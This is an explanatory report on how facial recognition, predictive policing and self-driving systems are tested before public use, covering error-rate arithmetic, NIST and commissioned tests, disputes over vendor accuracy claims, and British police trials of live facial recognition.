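# Developer-run and independent testing of facial recognition, predictive policing and self-driving vehicles before public use

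## What does it mean to test a system that acts on the public, and who can run the test?

Some automated systems act on people who never agreed to use them. Police run facial recognition over crowds and send patrols where software forecasts crime, and companies run driverless cars on public streets. Testing such a system means measuring how often it is right and wrong, and under what conditions, before it goes into general use. The company that built the system, the police force that wants to use it, a hired laboratory, a regulator or an independent journalist can run the test. These testers can get very different results, partly because they have different stakes and partly because they measure different things.

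### What the systems do, and what a mistake costs

Facial recognition software scores how similar two faces are. In live use, it compares every face that passes a street camera with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police want to find. When a score is high enough, nearby officers receive an alert and may stop the person. In retrospective use, an investigator submits a still image, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and gets back possible matches. A wrong live alert can lead to a stop and some questions, while a wrong retrospective match can lead to an arrest. Britain's police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that retrospective matches were intelligence and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not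 to use facial recognition* (2026) reports that police in the US city of Jacksonville treated possible matches as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, and arrested the wrong people.

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to produce either a map of places where crime is likely in the coming hours or a list of people at risk of committing or suffering violence. Commanders use these forecasts to direct patrols. A wrong forecast leaves little evidence of the error. Officers patrol a street where nothing was going to happen and stop and scrutinize its residents more, while a street that needed the patrol goes without one.

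A self-driving vehicle's software uses images and distance measurements from cameras, radar and usually laser sensors to control steering, braking and acceleration. A mistake can injure a passenger, or a cyclist who never chose to ride in the vehicle. Although these vehicles do not enforce the law, they show most clearly the difference between self-certification, where the maker declares its own product compliant, and type approval, where a public authority must approve the product before sale.

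Companies that sell bad products usually lose customers, but that pressure is weak here because the people affected by a system's mistakes did not buy it. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, a comparison of audit systems in fields from finance to health, call these people affected "non-users" and point out that companies making policing algorithms naturally put the needs of the police first. Pedestrians cannot choose which company's self-driving cars they encounter, and they can avoid a street camera only by avoiding the street. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed the police's facial recognition cameras and 173 arrests followed, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Almost everyone who passed the cameras was someone the police were not looking for.

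Police forces also dislike false alerts, because each one wastes an officer's time, but they weigh that time against the suspects they catch. A person stopped because of a false alert gets no benefit in return. Testing before rollout has to give these people much of the protection that customers elsewhere get from being able to choose a different product.

### Who can run the test

A developer's own engineers know the system best and can repeat a test after every change. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023), a survey of people who audit algorithms, observes that in-house auditors have good access and are well placed to get problems fixed, but that companies do not usually publish their findings. The police force or operator that deploys the system knows its own cameras, streets and watchlists, but may already have committed to buying it. Either the developer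 or the deployer can pay an outside laboratory to run the test.

Public laboratories can also run tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests facial recognition algorithms from many vendors, and the National Physical Laboratory is Britain's national institute for measurement. Regulators can test or inspect under legal powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has analysed self-driving car crashes. Some testers work without the developer's invitation. Journalists at ProPublica, who had no contract with Northpointe, analysed a score the company sold for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

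People often sort these testers into first, second and third parties, but definitions vary enough that the same tester can fit all three. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a first-party test as one done by the product's provider, a second-party test as one done by somebody with an interest in using the product, and a third-party test as one done by somebody independent of the provider who has no such interest. Because this distinction depends on control, a consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party test. Costanza-Chock and colleagues base the distinction on contracts, counting contractors as second parties and only people with no contractual tie to the company as third parties. Raji and colleagues describe an auditing convention in which a third party is an ostensibly independent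 body that somebody engages for the job.

| Tester | ISO/IEC | Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Raji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant whom the developer hires and controls | First party | Second party | Third party to some, but arguably not "external" |
| Government regulator | Second party, as a representative of users | Third party | Third party |
| Uninvited journalist | Third party | Third party | External oversight, not conventionally an audit |

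Calling a test independent helps sell the product. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount how the hiring-software company pymetrics marketed a peer-reviewed study of its product as a "third-party audit", although it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Researchers objected in an open letter. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a public account of how the English force tested its software, is a milder case. It describes as "independent" two studies that the force and national policing bodies commissioned from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory. The word is fair in that neither institution built or sold the software, but readers cannot tell from it who chose the questions or who could have withheld the results.

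A developer-run test is designed, run or reported by the people who built or sell the system. A commissioned test is done by an outside body that the developer or the deploying agency chose and paid. An independent test is done by a body that has no stake in the result, controls the design and can publish what it finds. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI models in general, adds that evaluators also need the means to run and repeat the test, since those who rely on borrowed equipment can lose it.

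### What the tester runs the test on

Two honest testers can get different results from the same system if one uses stored photographs and the other tests it in a railway station. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the standard for testing systems that recognise people by their bodies, distinguishes three kinds of evaluation.

In a technology evaluation, the tester runs the algorithm offline on stored images or video. This is easy to repeat and lets the tester compare several suppliers' algorithms on the same data. It also needs fewer people, because each of N people can stand in as an impostor for all the others. The tester can therefore estimate false match rates down to about one in N² instead of one in N, as ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2007), an earlier part of the series, explains. A technology evaluation leaves out the live encounter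 between a person and a camera.

How much a test on recordings leaves out depends on where the recordings came from. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used footage from 2022 in which 401 volunteers, most of them from acting and extras agencies, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each, among ordinary crowds. Such footage is much closer to police work than passport photographs are. But the volunteers were told not to look down at a phone as they approached the camera, the days were all bright and sunny, and the evaluation did not cover what a human operator might do to catch a wrong match.

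A scenario evaluation tests the whole system, including its cameras, in a mock-up of its intended use with a recruited test crew. The tester knows who everyone is, so can count misses and false alarms, and can time how long people take to get through. But the crew know they are in a test, and the tester controls or records the lighting and how the crew behave. The evaluation therefore does not show how the system performs on a real crowd on a wet evening.

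An operational evaluation measures the system in the place where it will work, on the people it will be used on. These conditions are realistic, but they make it hard to know whether the system's decisions were correct. NIST's slides on the standards, *ISO/IEC 19795 Biometric Performance Testing and Reporting*, explain that the tester needs extra observations or controls to find out. When police use facial recognition on the street, officers can check each alert by asking the person for identification, but a wanted person who walks past without setting off an alert leaves no record. An operational evaluation can therefore count wrong alerts fairly well but can hardly count misses unless the tester plants volunteers in the crowd.

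The standards cover only biometrics, but their distinctions apply loosely to self-driving cars and predictive policing. A self-driving developer can replay recorded sensor data, test the car on a closed track with dummy pedestrians, or test it on public roads. A predictive policing company can run its software on last year's records and compare the forecasts with the recorded crimes. Those records are a doubtful check on the forecasts, because they include only crimes that somebody reported or that officers came across, and what officers come across depends on where they went.

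ISO/IEC's 2021 standard excludes measuring people who deliberately try to defeat the system, and the part on operational evaluation, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2012), also excludes vulnerability testing. All three kinds of test leave security, privacy and human factors to other types of test. Leaving out human factors is a serious omission for police use. The Jacksonville arrests followed from what officers did with a list of candidates, and no one could have predicted that from the algorithm's accuracy scores.

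### Two error rates and one setting

Two rates describe the accuracy of live facial recognition. The true positive identification rate is the share of appearances by people on the watchlist that the system correctly flags. The false positive identification rate is the share of appearances by people not on the watchlist that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but more misses.

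The true positive rate is a share of the people on the watchlist who pass the camera, while the false positive rate is a share of everyone else who passes it, a far larger group. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. If the system has a true positive rate of 90% and gives one false alert for every 5,000 people not on the list, it flags 9 of the 10 people the police want and about 10 of the other 49,990. Officers receive about 19 alerts, and a little over half are for the wrong person.

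A police force could accurately report this result as "0.02% error", since there were 10 wrong alerts among 49,990 people. A critic could just as accurately report that about half of all alerts were wrong. The first figure is the chance that a passer-by who is not on the list sets off an alert, which somebody deciding whether to walk down the street might want to know. An officer needs the second figure, the chance that an alert is mistaken, before stopping anybody. An officer who has heard only "0.02%" may approach a stranger almost certain of having found a suspect, even though the alert is about as likely to be wrong as right.

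In general, if *n* people pass, *w* of them are on the watchlist, *t* is the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of alerts that are wrong = *f*(*n* − *w*) / [*f*(*n* − *w*) + *tw*].

The quantities *t* and *f* measure the software's performance, while *w* depends on whom the police put on the list and where they park the van. With 100 watchlist members in the same crowd, the same software would give 90 right alerts and 10 wrong ones. If no one in the crowd were on the watchlist, every alert would be wrong, but the false positive rate would still be one in 5,000.

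These numbers are realistic. At a threshold of 55 and with 18,000 images on the watchlist, the National Physical Laboratory found that the Corsight software had a true positive rate of 89% and a false positive rate of about one in 5,700. The laboratory also gave rates for other thresholds. Applying them to the crowd of 50,000 shows how much the results depend on the threshold, which the deploying agency can change.

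| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 9.4 | 60 | 87% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 9.2 | 26 | 74% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 50% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 22% |

If the setting were lowered from 55 to 45, the system would find an average of 0.5 more wanted people and produce about fifty more wrong alerts. At 45, it would produce one false alert per 830 faces, which exceeds the limit of one per 1,000 that British police guidance suggests for most deployments. A setting of 50 would stay within that limit, although about three in four alerts would be wrong.

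A very low false positive rate does not make a deployment useful. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial that cost £320,000. The trial produced one false match, a rate of roughly 0.0002%, but led to no arrests directly from facial recognition.

Watchlist size matters as much as the threshold, because every extra image is another chance for a stranger to resemble someone on the list. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that cutting the list from 18,000 images to 1,800 would reduce false alerts at threshold 55 from one in 5,700 to one in 57,000. It scaled both figures down from a test with a list of 180,000 images, in which volunteers made about 4,000 passes and set off seven false alerts, all caused by the same three people.

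## Do facial recognition developers' accuracy claims hold up in outside tests?

Facial recognition companies usually back their accuracy claims with results from NIST, which runs the largest public tests of the technology. Those results broadly confirm that the best algorithms can find the right face in a good photograph. They give much less support to claims that an algorithm works equally well for everyone, although they do support that claim for a few companies. NIST does not test the cameras or the staff, and problems with either can lead to a wrongful stop however good the algorithm is.

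### How NIST tests an algorithm

A developer sends NIST a compiled library, which is software that NIST can run without seeing how it works. *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, a report on searches of large databases, describes the entries as laboratory prototypes, mostly from commercial suppliers. NIST runs each one, without retraining or adjusting it, on photographs the developer has not seen. Most of the photographs come from US government files of mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

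In a one-to-one test, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as it would at a passport gate. NIST runs it on many pairs and calculates two error rates. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs of different people that the software accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs of the same person that it rejects.

In a one-to-many test, the software searches for a face in a gallery, a stored collection of N faces. NIST randomly mixes searches for people who are in the gallery with searches for people who are not, so that the software cannot distinguish them in advance. It calculates the miss rate from the first kind of search and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) from the second.

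NIST then publishes the results under each developer's name. Developers agree to this when they enter, so they cannot withhold a bad score. The test is independent, but each developer chooses which algorithm to submit.

The results fill many tables, and an algorithm that leads one can trail in another, so companies can choose which results to advertise. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) points readers to a ranking that uses no threshold for police investigations, in which a person looks through the most similar faces, and to results at a high threshold for automated uses such as aircraft boarding. When IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the one-to-many test that August, buyers still needed to know which photographs and which threshold the company meant.

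### Accuracy and group differences, from 2019 to 2026

NIST's best-known study of bias is now seven years old. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people and compared error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth. Only the mugshots had race recorded, so the researchers used country of birth for the other photographs, limiting these to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

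In the tests, false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In one-to-one tests, women had two to five times as many false positives as men. The oldest adults and the youngest children also had more false positives.

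Several algorithms from Chinese developers were exceptions, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. Some one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. One of these came from Idemia, which had publicly explained how it achieved this. A company that claimed equal treatment in 2019 could therefore have been telling the truth, but a buyer had to check the independent test results for that company.

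Accuracy has improved a great deal since 2019. More than 350 algorithms had entered the one-to-one test by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. An Iris ID algorithm that ranked slightly above the middle failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs at a threshold that accepts one false pair in a million. In 2019, failure rates ran from about 0.1% to more than 10%, on a somewhat different comparison and at a threshold ten times more lenient. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, August 2026) reports that the leaders are also closer together than before.

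Differences between demographic groups persisted in the September results, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026). NIST's one-to-many tables show how large these differences can be. For these tables, NIST searches a gallery of about 350,000 people using photographs of eight groups, made up of men and women born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST points to one result in which East Asian women had about 200 times as many false positives as Eastern European women, and to another in which no group had more than three times as many.

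The 200-fold difference partly reflects the makeup of the gallery. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had over three times as many people of her own group to be mistaken for. Dividing by the size of each group, as NIST does to estimate the underlying rate, reduces the difference to about sixtyfold. That is still very large, and a single accuracy figure for the whole population would not show it.

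One-to-one results show the same thing for narrower groups. NIST gives the example of an algorithm from Innovatrics, whose entries rank among the most accurate, set to a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. When NIST compared different people of the same sex, age group and country, the rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

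Even for the Polish men, the false match rate was higher than the nominal rate. A tester who pairs people at random will mostly compare faces that nobody would confuse, such as an old man's and a young woman's. Grother and colleagues showed that false match rates rise as the pairs become more alike, so they called random pairing inappropriate. A developer that quotes a false match rate should also state how it paired the faces.

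### Why a one-to-one figure understates false alerts

A one-to-one rate covers a single comparison, but a street camera compares each passer-by with all N faces on a watchlist. Suppose the comparisons are independent and each has the same false match rate. The chance that all N come out correctly is (1 − FMR)^N, and the chance of at least one false match is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR.

The approximation is good as long as N × FMR is well below 1. If a developer advertises a false match rate of one in a million, the false positive identification rate on a watchlist of 18,000 faces is about 18,000 × 0.000001 = 0.018, or one passer-by in 56. A crowd of 50,000 would set off about 900 false alerts. To match the National Physical Laboratory's estimate of one in 5,700 for a list of this size, a system that worked this way would need a false match rate of about one in 100 million.

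The makeup of the gallery also affects the risk of a false match. In an invented example from NIST, the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm falsely matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and never matches a woman with a man. A woman who is not in the gallery then has a 20,000 × 0.00001 = 20% chance of a false match (the exact formula gives 18%), while a man has a 0.8% chance. If police searched for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who were not in the gallery, they would get about 208 false matches, 200 of them for women, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

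This arithmetic does not apply to every product. Some developers adjust each score based on the whole gallery, and others use an index to skip most comparisons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* therefore warns that the formula fails for some algorithms, whose group differences need separate one-to-many tests. In the 2019 study, the false positive rates of algorithms from Idemia, NEC, Toshiba and a few others stayed about the same as the gallery grew. A company with such a product can fairly object if a critic multiplies its one-to-one rate by the size of a watchlist, but it should then publish a measured one-to-many rate.

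### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Much of the public argument about biased facial recognition goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), a study of gender classification, which is a different task from recognising individuals. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled them by skin type. They then had services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, classify each person as male or female. The services misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

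The services had to classify gender, not identify anyone. A gender classifier assigns a single photograph to one of two categories, while a recognition algorithm measures how similar two faces are. A high error rate in gender classification therefore does not show how often recognition will lead police to the wrong person. Grother and colleagues complained that people had widely cited the result as evidence about recognition. They still called it a cautionary tale, because it showed that group membership can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces and that developers differ a lot. Their own study found large group differences in recognition too, mainly in false positives.

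Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions. The repeat test also included Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, original test | Same photographs, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
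| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Microsoft said it had broadened the data it used for training and testing. IBM produced a better algorithm. According to Grother and colleagues, IBM also studied the cause and concluded that skin type alone had very little effect on the classifier's decisions. Two years later IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire its feature that predicts gender.

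The table is good evidence that public criticism led companies to improve their systems. The companies the researchers had named improved quickly, while the two they had not named performed about as badly as the others had at first. The table is weaker evidence about how well the new versions work in general, because both tests used the same photographs and a company could improve its score by concentrating on similar faces.

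Amazon disputed the study's result. It said that the researchers had used an outdated version, that classifying gender is different from recognising a person, and that its own test on more than 12,000 images had found no significant differences between ethnic groups. Gender classification does differ from recognition, but Amazon sold both, and outsiders could not check a test Amazon had run on its own images.

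### The dispute over Amazon Rekognition

Amazon had already faced a similar dispute about identification. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's cloud-based facial recognition service, which US police were using. The ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 arrest photographs and searched it for all 535 members of Congress, using the default confidence threshold of 80%. Rekognition falsely matched 28 members with people who had been arrested.

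Amazon replied that an 80% confidence threshold suited uses such as finding celebrities in photographs, and that it recommended 99% where accuracy was important. It ran its own version of the test, searching for members of Congress in a gallery of more than 850,000 faces at the 99% threshold, and reported no false matches.

Both results can be right, because the threshold alone could account for the difference. The ACLU showed the results a customer would get by using the product as supplied. A rate of 28 in 535 is about 5%. If the service compared each pair separately, that rate on a gallery of 25,000 corresponds to only about one false match per 480,000 comparisons, which an engineer could have presented as a good result.

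Amazon showed that a much safer setting existed, but not how many wanted people the service would miss at that setting. Finding no false matches in 535 searches also does not mean that the true rate is zero, since a rate of one in 180 would produce the same result about 5% of the time.

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's best-known police customers, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not set a threshold. That supports the ACLU's decision to test the default setting. It also shows that a developer's defence is weak when it relies on advice its customers can ignore. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face matching in 2020.

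NIST stresses that similarity scores are not probabilities and that each developer chooses its own scale, so a score of 80% does not mean that four in five matches are correct. All the matches reported in the ACLU's test scored at least 80%, and all of them were wrong.

The ACLU's claim about race is harder to judge because the test could not separate the algorithm's effect from that of the gallery of arrest photographs. Eleven of the 28 false matches (39%) were people of colour, although people of colour made up about 20% of Congress. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. But the racial make-up of the gallery could have caused some of the gap, just as the number of women in a gallery affects how often women are falsely matched.

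### Clearview's panel and the FTC's cases

Clearview AI, which sells police a tool for searching billions of photographs taken from the internet, based a test of its own product on the ACLU's. In October 2019 a three-person panel, including a former chief judge of New York State, searched for 834 US legislators and declared the product 100% accurate. Clearview told customers that the panel had followed the ACLU's method, and the ACLU objected strongly.

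The two tests measured nearly opposite things. The ACLU searched for people who should not have been in the gallery, so every match was an error. Clearview's panel searched for politicians, whose portraits are all over the internet, so the database almost always contained a correct match. The panel's test showed that Clearview is good at finding well-photographed people, but not what the software returns when the person is missing from the database, which is when a search can lead police to a stranger. Clearview had arranged the test, and no panel member specialized in testing facial recognition.

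Clearview's claim to accuracy nevertheless held up quite well, even though the test behind it was poor. When the company entered NIST's tests in 2021, it ranked among the top ten of nearly 100 developers in one-to-many search, a strong result by the standards of the time. Police forces that bought the product in 2019 had no good way of knowing how accurate it was.

IntelliVision advertised that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had no gender or racial bias, and had been trained on millions of faces. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company lacked evidence for the accuracy and bias claims. According to the FTC, IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of them. The agency also challenged a claim that photographs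 and videos could not fool the system. IntelliVision settled, and the order forbids it to make such claims without competent testing to support them.

A factual claim made without a reasonable basis violates US advertising law, so the FTC did not have to prove how biased IntelliVision's software was. Grother and colleagues evaluated two of the company's algorithms for NIST in 2019, but taking part in NIST's tests does not stop a company from advertising claims that the results do not support.

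The pharmacy chain Rite Aid bought facial recognition technology and used it in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the chain had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it, or even asked about it, although one supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Staff had also filled the watchlist with poor images from security cameras and phones. The system produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, a single watchlist image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country.

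Staff acting on these alerts confronted customers and told some to leave, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, and searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, which it said concerned a pilot programme it had ended years earlier, but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. Any trial in a few stores that logged and checked alerts would have exposed a fault that could send hundreds of alerts for one person to stores from New York to Los Angeles.

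### What a NIST result leaves out

Developers choose whether to enter NIST's tests. Amazon does not appear among the developers in the 2019 study, and it argued at the time that nobody could download Rekognition and test it outside Amazon's cloud. Clearview sold its product to police for years before it entered. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that, since October 2026, new entrants to the one-to-many test have also had to reach a minimum one-to-one accuracy. This spares NIST from testing weak algorithms, but buyers will learn less from the one-to-many tables about the least accurate products.

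The algorithm NIST tested may also differ from the one a police force runs. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec, a German supplier, said its latest NIST entry fell between two of its commercial versions in accuracy and bias. The British government was using an older release. Versions can differ a lot. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that one company's new algorithm came 178th in a category where its predecessor had come 289th. A buyer still running the old software can't use the new ranking as evidence of how that software performs.

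NIST explains in *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) that its low error rates came from mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. The 2019 study used no surveillance video. Critics have said that such images are too good to represent real use, and NIST accepts that it lacks some kinds of bad picture. But it rightly replies that large group differences in false positives appear even in good portraits, so better cameras will not remove them. Poor lighting on dark skin, or a camera set too low for a tall person, does raise the miss rate, and a test on portraits will understate how often this happens.

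Competition between developers does not necessarily help people on the street. Grother and colleagues observed that developers who enter NIST's tests have a prime incentive to lower the overall miss rate, which helps the police more than passers-by. NIST has since added tables of differences between groups, and companies now compete on those results too. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* describes how Idemia used the tables to advertise near-identical false match rates across groups. The claim rested on NIST's measurements and fits the company's record in 2019.

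A company can truthfully report equal rates for the groups it names and still have a large gap among other groups. In July 2022, false match rates for the worst-off group ranged from about 6 times to more than 300 times the average across groups, depending on the algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*; for Corsight, which was then advertising equal rates for Black and white men and women, the figure was about 21 times.

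A police force also has to choose a threshold, and often uses the one its supplier recommends. If the supplier based that recommendation on a population unlike the one the police will scan, false alerts will be more common than expected. NIST advises buyers to consider outside tests before deployment, to run large numbers of searches on the actual system, and to set the threshold for whichever group has the most false positives. A buyer could not have learned how to do that from most of the developers' claims described here.

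Finally, NIST does not test what people do with a match. In many investigations police use no threshold, and the software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50. If the person in the photograph is not in the database, all 50 are wrong, however accurate the algorithm. The investigator must then reject them all, but Grother and colleagues cite research showing that people are often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved mistaken facial recognition matches, mostly of Black people.

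## What did outside tests of British police facial recognition find, and when were they done?

Outside testers have found that the software British police use on the street produces few false alerts at a strict threshold. They disagree about how many wanted people it finds. They also found that false matches at more lenient thresholds were mainly of Black and Asian people. All of these tests came after police had started using the systems on the public, about ten years after in the case of the national database of custody photographs.

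| Software and user | First police use | Outside test | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC, Metropolitan Police trials | 2016 | Academics watched six trials, 2018–19 | July 2019 |
| NEC, Metropolitan and South Wales forces | 2016 and 2017 | Laboratory test with volunteers, filmed in 2022 | 2023 |
| Cognitec, Police National Database | 2013 | Laboratory test, commissioned in winter 2023 | December 2025 |
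| Corsight, Essex Police | August 2024 | Cambridge street test and laboratory replay, both 2025 | March 2026 |

### The London trials and the Bridges judgment

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, held ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, using software from the Japanese company NEC. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of them and published a review in July 2019. The software produced 42 matches that they could assess. Staff in the control room dismissed 16 as not credible. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people, lost four in the crowd and checked the identity of 22. The match was correct for eight of them and wrong for 14.

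Only 19% of the matches (eight out of 42) were correct, which is why Police Professional titled its article *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. That headline counts the four people who disappeared into the crowd as errors. If those four matches had all been correct, the share would have been 29%. The Met put its error rate at about one in 1,000 because it divided the wrong alerts by every face scanned. The two figures are compatible because almost everyone who passes a camera is not on the watchlist.

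The review also contains a rare measurement of how well human checking works. Staff dismissed 16 matches, and officers stopped 14 people because of false matches that staff had missed. If all 16 dismissed matches were wrong, staff caught about half of the false matches.

Fussey and Murray called for the trials to stop until the force had addressed their concerns, including the unclear legal basis. The Met rejected the review as unbalanced and began using the technology regularly in January 2020. In the force's own evaluation, written with the National Physical Laboratory, police staff had walked through the crowds as test subjects, and the software had picked out about 70% of them.

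In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled on Cardiff resident Edward Bridges's case against South Wales Police, which also used NEC's software. Public bodies in Britain have an equality duty, which requires them to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes. The force had never checked whether the software was biased. The judges found it understandable that NEC kept the details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but held that this did not release the force from its duty. They also rejected the argument that a human check on every match was enough.

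The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but it ruled against the force for failing to find out whether it was. Police must therefore make reasonable enquiries about bias, although the judgment did not prescribe a test or a pass mark.

A year later the Met won Home Office money for a proper test. According to the National Physical Laboratory (2023), the Met and South Wales Police hired the laboratory at the end of 2021. In the summer of 2022, volunteers walked past cameras during five real deployments. At a threshold of 0.6 on NEC's scale, the software found 89% of the volunteers and, with a watchlist of 10,000, gave about one false alert per 6,000 people. Differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at that setting, but at lower settings Black volunteers set off more false alerts than others. The Met now had good evidence for its choice of threshold,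 more than three years after it began using facial recognition regularly.

### How Essex chose its software

Essex Police started using live facial recognition in August 2024. It bought the system from Digital Barriers, which supplied software made by Corsight, and recorded the purchase in *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026). During procurement, the force asked for independent evidence on bias, and the supplier provided results from NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security, both dated July 2022. The force recorded that both tests found Corsight's algorithms had one of the lowest "bias differentials" of any tested.

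The force used "bias differential" to mean the difference in false match rates between groups, and the groups it named for NIST's test were Black and white men and women. NIST's figures from the same month covered a wider range of groups and were much less favourable. A force that relied on the supplier's summary would not have learned that Corsight's false match rate for its worst-off group was, as noted earlier, about 21 times its average.

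Jennings explains that Britain had no agreed national standard or compulsory test for live facial recognition. Each force had to make "reasonable endeavours" to get test results from its supplier. The enquiries in Essex that followed from the Bridges judgment therefore began with asking the supplier for its evidence.

The force also relied on a test of a different product. In its earlier impact assessment, it promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false positive rates equal between groups. Campaigners at Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Each developer has its own scoring scale, so a threshold of 0.6 for NEC's software can't be used to set Corsight's. Essex ran Corsight at 55 out of 100 in every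 deployment. Jennings now states that any threshold is specific to the software.

Big Brother Watch accused the force of accepting the company's claims unquestioningly and deploying a system it had not tested. Essex did commission two outside studies within its first year of using the system, though no law specifically required it to. But it had scanned more than two million faces before it acted on the studies.

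### Two tests of the same software

In the first study, by the University of Cambridge, 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford during real deployments in early 2025. At a threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist, Biometric Update reports. It identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than people from other ethnic groups. False matches were very rare.

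Essex stopped its deployments after receiving this report, with the last one on 26 August 2025. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, says the force had already paused before the ICO's audit, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The force told reporters the same. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* attributes the pause to the audit, which is hard to accept because the audit took place in November.

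The National Physical Laboratory's report reached the force three months after the Cambridge one. The laboratory ran Corsight's software on the video from 2022, with the same 401 volunteers it had used to test NEC's software. At a threshold of 55, the software identified 89% of the volunteers, and the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups in correct or false matches.

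After receiving the two reports, Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, what threshold to use. According to the force, Taylor advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need, and saw no support for going above 55 because officers would miss dangerous offenders. Lowering the threshold to 51 would find 1.7% more people but increase false alarms by 0.23%, which Taylor did not think was necessarily worth it. The 0.23% figure appears to come from the laboratory's list of 180,000 images. On a list a tenth as long, the increase would be about a tenth as large, so the case against 51 was weaker than it seemed.

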